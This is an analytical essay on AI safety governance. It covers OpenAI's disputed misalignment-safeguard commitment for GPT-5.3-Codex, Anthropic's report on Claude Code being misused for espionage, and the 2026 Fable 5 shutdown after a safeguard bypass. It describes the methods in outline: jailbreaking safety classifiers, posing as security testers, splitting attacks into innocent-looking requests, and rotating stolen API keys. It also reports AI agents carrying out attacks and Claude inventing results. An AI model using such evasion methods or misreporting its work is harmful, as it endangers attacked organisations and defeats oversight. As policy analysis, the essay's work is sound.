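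Two other passages in the framework are relevant. One gives some support to OpenAI, because it discusses long-range autonomy as a separate ability and names a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model is also High in some dangerous field. The other favours the Midas Project, because it lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would do no harm. On that reading, OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in a safeguards report, with evidence, rather than using it to skip the report.

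*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, connected the cybersecurity rating with misalignment before The Midas Project did. It described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, though this doesn't settle whether autonomy was a further condition.

On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI also weakened its position by waiting until the day it released the model to explain, in the system card, what it had meant. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. If OpenAI had done so, it would probably have faced criticism for narrowing the rule, but not an accusation of breaking it.

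### Whether the model was autonomous

Even if OpenAI is reading its framework correctly, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model hadn't demonstrated this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

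The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* supports OpenAI, because it found that the model was still weak at long-range planning and completed none of the scenarios in a test of multi-stage attacks. But CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI's own system card also says the model's results on simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".

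OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because the tests hadn't shown any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the clause.

### What outsiders couldn't find out

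A small watchdog group was able to use the public documents to make a specific accusation within five days of the release. OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI therefore came close to conceding a violation.

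Several other facts were available only inside the company. The clause covers "large-scale" internal use but doesn't define the term, and the card doesn't give the number of employees who used the model. Outsiders also couldn't see the reasoning of the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews such decisions, or any drafts from 2025 that might show what the clause was intended to mean.

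Much of this evidence should exist. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the reports the committee receives and the decisions it makes, and lets employees request a summary. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so an employee who knew of a violation could report it with less fear of retaliation. The state could also demand the records.

It isn't known whether the state has done so in this case. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No decision on the complaint appears to have been made public since. Without one, companies still don't know how a court would interpret an unclear promise, or whether a company may decide for itself afterward what the promise meant.

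The attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter, the attacks that its experimental agents carried out during the summer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Part of the argument resembles the Midas Project's, since the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also says that it had trouble getting evidence. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that it accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to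 get information that is unavailable to a watchdog group.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced another way to check its internal practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work on site to examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could have found out how many employees used GPT-5.3-Codex and how well the monitoring worked. But the programme is voluntary, so it is weaker than a mandatory audit.

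### A promise too vague to break

The Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment, but for anyone worried about criminals using the model to hack, its safeguards against misuse mattered more. OpenAI was unusually frank about these in the system card. One was a filter that checked users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI paid for or arranged 1,375 hours of attempts to find universal jailbreaks for this filter, and the testers found six that worked completely and 14 that worked partly. AISI built another in only about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, AISI's jailbreak got through on about 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests.

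OpenAI released the model anyway. It said the jailbreaks the hired testers had found were no reason to delay and that it would fix them. It also argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them. This may be right, since an attacker who gets past a filter can still lose their account.

The framework required misuse safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. It sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, on the committee's advice. An outsider who thinks the decision was wrong therefore can't show that it broke the rule. Critics could make a stronger case under the misalignment clause because it was more specific, even though the published evidence about misuse was at least as worrying.

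### The incentive to promise less

The main objection to laws like SB 53 is that they give companies a reason to write rules that are hard to break, since a company can be fined for breaking the rules it writes. The Midas Project would have had no case if OpenAI's framework had said that the company "may consider" misalignment safeguards "as appropriate". A more precise rule, such as requiring the safeguards above a certain score on a named autonomy test, would have made a violation easy to prove. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

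Existing frameworks leave plenty of room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The study concludes that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

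The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. They also use a standard that mature industries took decades to reach. And they don't show that fines make companies vaguer, because the study appeared in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The frameworks were already vague before the law fined companies for breaking them. Scoring the versions published since January 2026 in the same way would test the objection better.

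Companies can also loosen a clear rule, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework OpenAI would release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would even consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival, the framework requires it to announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

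In February 2026, OpenAI narrowed the misalignment clause through the note in the system card, but in August, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it announced tighter controls. It said that it now monitored every use of its Astra model as an agent, including in training, and that its security staff could interrupt dangerous activity. This was a large improvement on February's monitoring, which took place after the fact. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that it requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI also said that it was preparing a new version of the framework. The attack is a more likely cause of these changes than the Midas Project's complaint six months earlier.

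### Whether public criticism is enough

Defenders of published frameworks reply that if a company weakens its rules, people can see it and object. Fortune did report the April 2025 changes the next day, and critics noticed the note about GPT-5.3-Codex within days, although OpenAI had put it deep inside a long technical document. Comparative scoring also lets critics ask why a company won't promise what a competitor already has. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

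Criticism works less well when a rule was vague from the start, because there is no earlier, stricter version to compare it with. The scoring study found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. If a company doesn't list its changes and give reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether it is making a sensible update or backing away from a commitment. Even when it is obviously backing away, someone has to impose consequences. OpenAI didn't withdraw GPT-5.3-Codex or accept the Midas Project's interpretation.

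A company may not need to reword a rule to avoid it if the company decides when the rule begins to apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework says that once a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026, when Astra was approaching that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described the required safeguards in the same announcement. OpenAI may have followed the framework as intended by preparing the safeguards early. But because OpenAI decides when to make the rating, outsiders can't tell from the announcements whether Astra had already reached the Critical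 level while OpenAI was still developing it.

Legislators could limit this freedom by specifying what a framework must contain. The European Union specifies more than California does. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI now wants a stricter law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A common standard would reduce the disadvantage of making stricter promises than one's rivals, but it could also favour large companies. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control business, told Fortune that OpenAI may be able to absorb the cost of the requirements it proposed more easily than its competitors.

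## Anthropic's 2025 espionage report: telling others how a model was misused

When someone gets past a developer's safeguards and uses its model to attack others, the developer's records may show who the targets were and how the attack worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published accounts of such misuse. The best known, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks.

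### The campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. It investigated for ten days and concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, which would be three to five organisations.

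The attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing its clients' defences. They divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the person in charge spent two to ten minutes.

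The campaign was less automatic than the percentage suggests. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its results. Still, Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

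### What readers could do with the report

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it detected the group. An organisation that received a private warning could have removed the intruders and changed stolen passwords weeks before that. Anthropic didn't say how many organisations it had warned or how quickly.

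Other AI developers could use the public report most directly. They learned that attackers were posing as security testers and splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests, which a filter that judges each request separately could miss. They could search their own records for the same pattern. Anthropic improved its filters and started work on a system to detect such attacks early.

Security teams at other organisations got less out of the report. They couldn't use it to check whether the group had been in their own networks. Anthropic advised them to try AI for tasks such as detecting threats and finding vulnerabilities, but that was already reasonable advice before the campaign. They did learn that a few people could now attack many organisations at once, which is a reason to automate some defences.

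### The missing indicators

To make that check, the hospital would have needed indicators of compromise. If Anthropic had listed the internet addresses that the attackers used, for example, any organisation could have searched its logs for them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who said such reports usually include domain names, file signatures and the names of the attackers' tools. djnn found none of these in Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques Anthropic described. Releasing indicators was possible, since the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier in its report on a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using AI.

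Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. This is a good answer for the organisations Anthropic had warned directly, because a direct warning is more useful to them than a public list, but a weaker one for anyone the group attacked without Claude. Anthropic couldn't know who those victims were and so couldn't warn them, but they might have recognised an address on a public list. Secrecy also protected little by November, since the group had lost its accounts in September and could assume that Anthropic had told others. The authorities may have wanted silence to protect their own investigation, but Klein didn't mention this in the remarks that CyberScoop published.

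The lack of detail also made the report hard to check. On 14 November, Anthropic corrected a claim in its public summary that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Readers had no data to check either version.

They couldn't test the attribution to China either. Klein said it was based on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and smaller clues, such as the attackers keeping office hours and taking weekends off. He said he couldn't disclose all of the evidence. SC Media noted that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the group wanted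 to be noticed.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The attack is weak evidence against open-source models, because the attackers misused Anthropic's own closed model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and its investigators were alert. But it also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had made things up, which it would have left out if it had only wanted to advertise.

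Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave the fairest criticism. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks, but said that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often it had failed or how often people had stepped in. Attackers would have learned little from a published failure rate that they couldn't find out by using Claude.

### Indicators that expire

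Anthropic's later reporting is more specific. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators for several of the hacking groups it covers. Outsiders can also check part of it against Microsoft's July description of one group's method of stealing data and delivering malware. The 2025 criticism may have contributed to the change, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

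However, indicators may be losing some of their value. The Russian espionage group that Microsoft had also studied used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents altered the malware until the products no longer recognised it. A file signature matches only one exact version of a file, so a published signature is useless against the next version, though it can still help an organisation discover a past break-in.

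Public reports also take time to appear. The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted as early as December 2025, so any indicators from those first cases were about nine months old when they became public. Companies and agencies that received them privately may have had them much sooner.

### A private channel between developers

One private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the AI industry. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides into three categories:

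- vulnerabilities in the models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to the models, including who is trying to gain access to them or manipulate them, and the technical traces they leave
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking ability

The espionage campaign would have produced information in each category: a trick that got past Claude's safeguards, a group of attackers for other developers to watch for, and evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. Some companies that received indicators from Anthropic may be Forum members, but Anthropic's report doesn't mention the Forum.

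The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and detecting attackers. None explicitly covers warning a hospital or a bank that someone may be attacking it. The channel can help OpenAI recognise a group that Anthropic has banned, but it wasn't designed to warn the group's victims.

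The same brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The last column of the table applies the distinction to the espionage case.

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | In the espionage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuous | Anthropic gave indicators to companies with sharing agreements |
| Incident reporting | Telling an authority about a defined kind of event | After the event, by a deadline | Anthropic notified the authorities, before California's reporting law took effect |
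| Incident response | Stopping the damage and recovering from it | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Anthropic closed the accounts |

The Forum keeps these apart because a developer might not warn a rival about a jailbreak if doing so legally obliged it to file an incident report. The Forum also argues that near misses and other minor events belong in voluntary channels, because too many reports would make the serious ones harder to notice. It adds that requiring companies to send reports doesn't give anyone the ability to act on them.

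These are reasonable points, but they also suit the Forum's members, which are among the companies that would have to file the reports. A narrower legal definition of an incident makes a government depend more on companies to voluntarily report whatever falls outside it.

### What the members have shared

The evidence that the agreement works comes almost entirely from the Forum. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, and used them to improve their models' security. It gave no numbers and described no specific case. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had reviewed the companies' practices and called the details of how they used the agreement "unclear".

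Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported in February that such attempts were increasing.

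Distillation is partly a security problem. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that attackers of all kinds can use the copy if whoever made it releases it openly (Frontier Model Forum published the testimony). But distillation also threatens the members' profits, so they would have had reason to cooperate against it even if it endangered no one else. Their cooperation doesn't show that they would pass on a warning that mainly helped a rival or embarrassed themselves.

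Meserole also told the subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and on whether the public could obtain information they voluntarily give the government. He wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels, because trusted relationships take time to build.

Others would rather create new bodies. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, called for an AI threat fusion center. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that involves the chip maker NVIDIA, announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an exchange to combine what AI developers, cloud companies and others know about attacks by AI agents. Meserole is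 probably right that a new body would start slowly, but the Forum's agreement covers only AI developers, and the best evidence about an attack may be on the victim's computers.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025), came out a month before Anthropic's announcement and stated that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's findings are closer to OpenAI's than its original account suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the attacks it had seen relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that AI had mainly reduced the labour they required.

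OpenAI's 2026 reports contain little for people who defend networks. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), is mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts about data centres and tariffs. When OpenAI caught people using its models for phishing emails and routine code, it closed the accounts and gave indicators to industry partners, according to its page *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Anthropic had handled its indicators in much the same way in 2025.

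Google has a wider view because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's findings with information from Google's Gemini models and other research. Google can therefore detect AI in an attack that never involved Gemini, as it did with the zero-day exploit it reported in May. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google didn't think the attackers had used Gemini and didn't identify the model they used. Without knowing the model, Google couldn't tell the provider which account to close, if there was one.

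### What a provider can't see

A developer's records are the most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, but each developer has only its own. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only what people did with Claude. If an attacker uses one company's model to study a target and another's to write code, each company sees only part of the work, and neither part necessarily looks like an attack. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduced its February report, OpenAI noted that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one model. An attacker who loses an account can also move to a developer outside the Forum, such as xAI or any of the Chinese companies.

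Attackers can also hide behind a provider's real customers. Software that uses Claude identifies itself with a secret key, and criminals steal and resell these keys. Anthropic's September report describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker used a tool that spread requests over many keys, so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

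By comparing records, members of the Forum could find some of the people who switch between their services, but not anyone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will move to open-weight models if these become about as cost-effective as closed ones, if the safeguards on closed models become too strict, or if most attacks don't need the best model. OpenAI has reported that a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" already favours Chinese open-weight models that its staff run locally.

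Better safeguards stop some attacks but push other attackers towards models that nobody monitors. These attackers have to work with less capable models, since open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but defenders no longer have a provider's records to consult. They have to rely on evidence from victims' machines, where it is often hard to tell whether AI was involved. Victims also tend not to report attacks, and only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, according to the US Department of Justice.

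The gap makes the developers' reports harder to interpret. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, which involved distillation. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or the remaining misuse may have been too well hidden for Anthropic to find.

### Whether sharing has stopped an attack

The clearest candidate is Google's zero-day case. The exploit let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. However, mistakes in the criminals' code had probably already disrupted the planned mass attack. Google's warning was also ordinary coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, and would have worked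 the same way if a person had written the exploit without AI.

There is no comparable public case of an organisation blocking an attack because it had read a developer's misuse report. Such cases would be hard to detect, since companies rarely announce that they have blocked an address from a list. The attack method described in Anthropic's 2025 report has since become more common. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the method, helped by free software that automates much of the work. Publishing the report didn't prevent the method from spreading, but there is no evidence that it caused the spread.

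All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. The tip helped Anthropic find and remove the account behind the operation.

A warning about hacking usually has to arrive faster than a published report can. One criminal in Anthropic's September report found a way into a company that sells AI services, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A private message after the first break-in might have protected some of the others. The Forum hasn't published how quickly its members pass on such warnings, and most of the 30 companies can't have been members, because it has only six members.

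## The Fable 5 shutdown: a weakness reported to government and not to the public

A private warning about an AI model can also go to a government, which can order a company to act. In June 2026 Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released that week. About a day later, a government order led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. The order didn't describe the danger, and most of what outsiders know about the weakness comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play it down.

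### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a restricted programme Anthropic had started in April. Fable 5 was for the general public. Filters called classifiers monitored its conversations, and if a request looked like hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

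*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the weakness while testing Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else. Officials suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but doesn't name them.

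On 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the licence requirement the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

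### What the directive explained

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted citizens of every foreign country. The letter didn't specify which military-intelligence use the models made possible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the weakness to the company only verbally.

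The legal basis was also uncertain. Users of Fable 5 over the internet receive answers but not the model itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this counts as an export under the existing rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a list of questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, who had run them, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. One of the four, Ted Lieu, had already called for such specifics in 2024.

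### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious.

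Anthropic denied that the bypass did this. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the flaws it had seen minor and already known. It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also said that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got slightly past them would reach only more of these harmless tasks. In its view, Amazon's researchers had done no more than that.

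Independent opinion mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the behaviour in the report as ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and isn't an obvious partisan. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, thought what Fable 5 had revealed was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire. Dozens of other experts signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that they hadn't yet read the report.

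The administration's case is stronger if Amazon's finding was a sign of a wider problem. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads the team at AISI that attacks models' safeguards, announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that AISI's testers got harmful answers within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic's statement on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak was consistent with these results, but it didn't mention AISI's progress.

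Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to the weakness. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. After the administration approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off one such company when the government asked. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos, although Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Worries about foreign access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

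Outsiders could judge the order's scope and legal basis once they had the letter. But they couldn't repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models, because its posts didn't identify the flaws. They also had no government assessment to check it against, and Amazon said it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

### The terms of the return

The Commerce Department partly relented on 26 June and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which says Anthropic had promised to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

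Anthropic again gives the most detailed account of what had changed. It says it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support that prediction. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why weaknesses in the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

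Anthropic made several commitments to share information with the US government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, along with any new safeguards it builds in response
- its reports on attackers, before it publishes them
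- participation in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which an executive order of 2 June had set up

All of this information goes to officials. Anthropic didn't promise to tell the public about significant jailbreaks, and in its post it mentioned no promise by the government to explain its next order. Anthropic argued that such decisions need a transparent process set out in law.

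Independent researchers did get a better way to report weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's new programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme doesn't pay them or cover other dangers, such as biological weapons.

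### How a planned system would have handled it

The US had no settled procedure for a report like Amazon's. Joe O'Brien and colleagues had proposed one two years earlier in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, but their system was meant for newly discovered abilities. Amazon had found a weakness in a safeguard, and Anthropic had already announced Mythos's hacking skills in April. Still, O'Brien and colleagues recognised that safeguard weaknesses and dangerous abilities overlap, because a jailbreak may give someone access to a dangerous ability.

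| Step | In the 2024 proposal | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | A developer, hired tester, government tester or independent researcher reports a dangerous ability | Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and Amazon told Anthropic |
| Intake point | One government office receives reports through a secure channel | Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary |
| Triage | The office judges how urgent the report is and passes it to the agency responsible, which checks it | The Commerce Department restricted the models about a day later and published no assessment |
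| Defenders warned | Agencies and companies prepare, and use the model to find and fix weak points | Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 |

The proposed intake office would have about 15 staff and cost $8 million a year. O'Brien and colleagues considered several homes for it, including the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the department's US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. They noted that companies might worry less about reporting to the institute because it is part of a non-regulatory agency. After June 2026, companies would have more reason to hesitate before reporting to the bureau, because it administers the rules used against Anthropic.

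The most important difference was in triage. The proposal would have sent a report about hacking to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to verify. It also recommended a scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by likely effect into categories such as "track", "attend" and "act". An obvious early check would have been whether models already on the market could do the same thing. If Anthropic's tests are right, those models could, and the report would probably have received a low rating. Anthropic could then have built its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. If CISA had also considered AISI's results, it might have rated the problem higher.

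Better triage wouldn't have ruled out a harsh response. The proposal lists export controls and a pause in deployment among the possible measures. It also warned in 2024 that there was no clear way to settle a disagreement between a developer and its outside testers about how serious a finding was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

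1. How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can other people get hold of the technique?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. AISI's finding might score higher on the second. Some of the companies drafting the scale would have their own models judged on it, so the scores would be more credible if CAISI or AISI assigned them.

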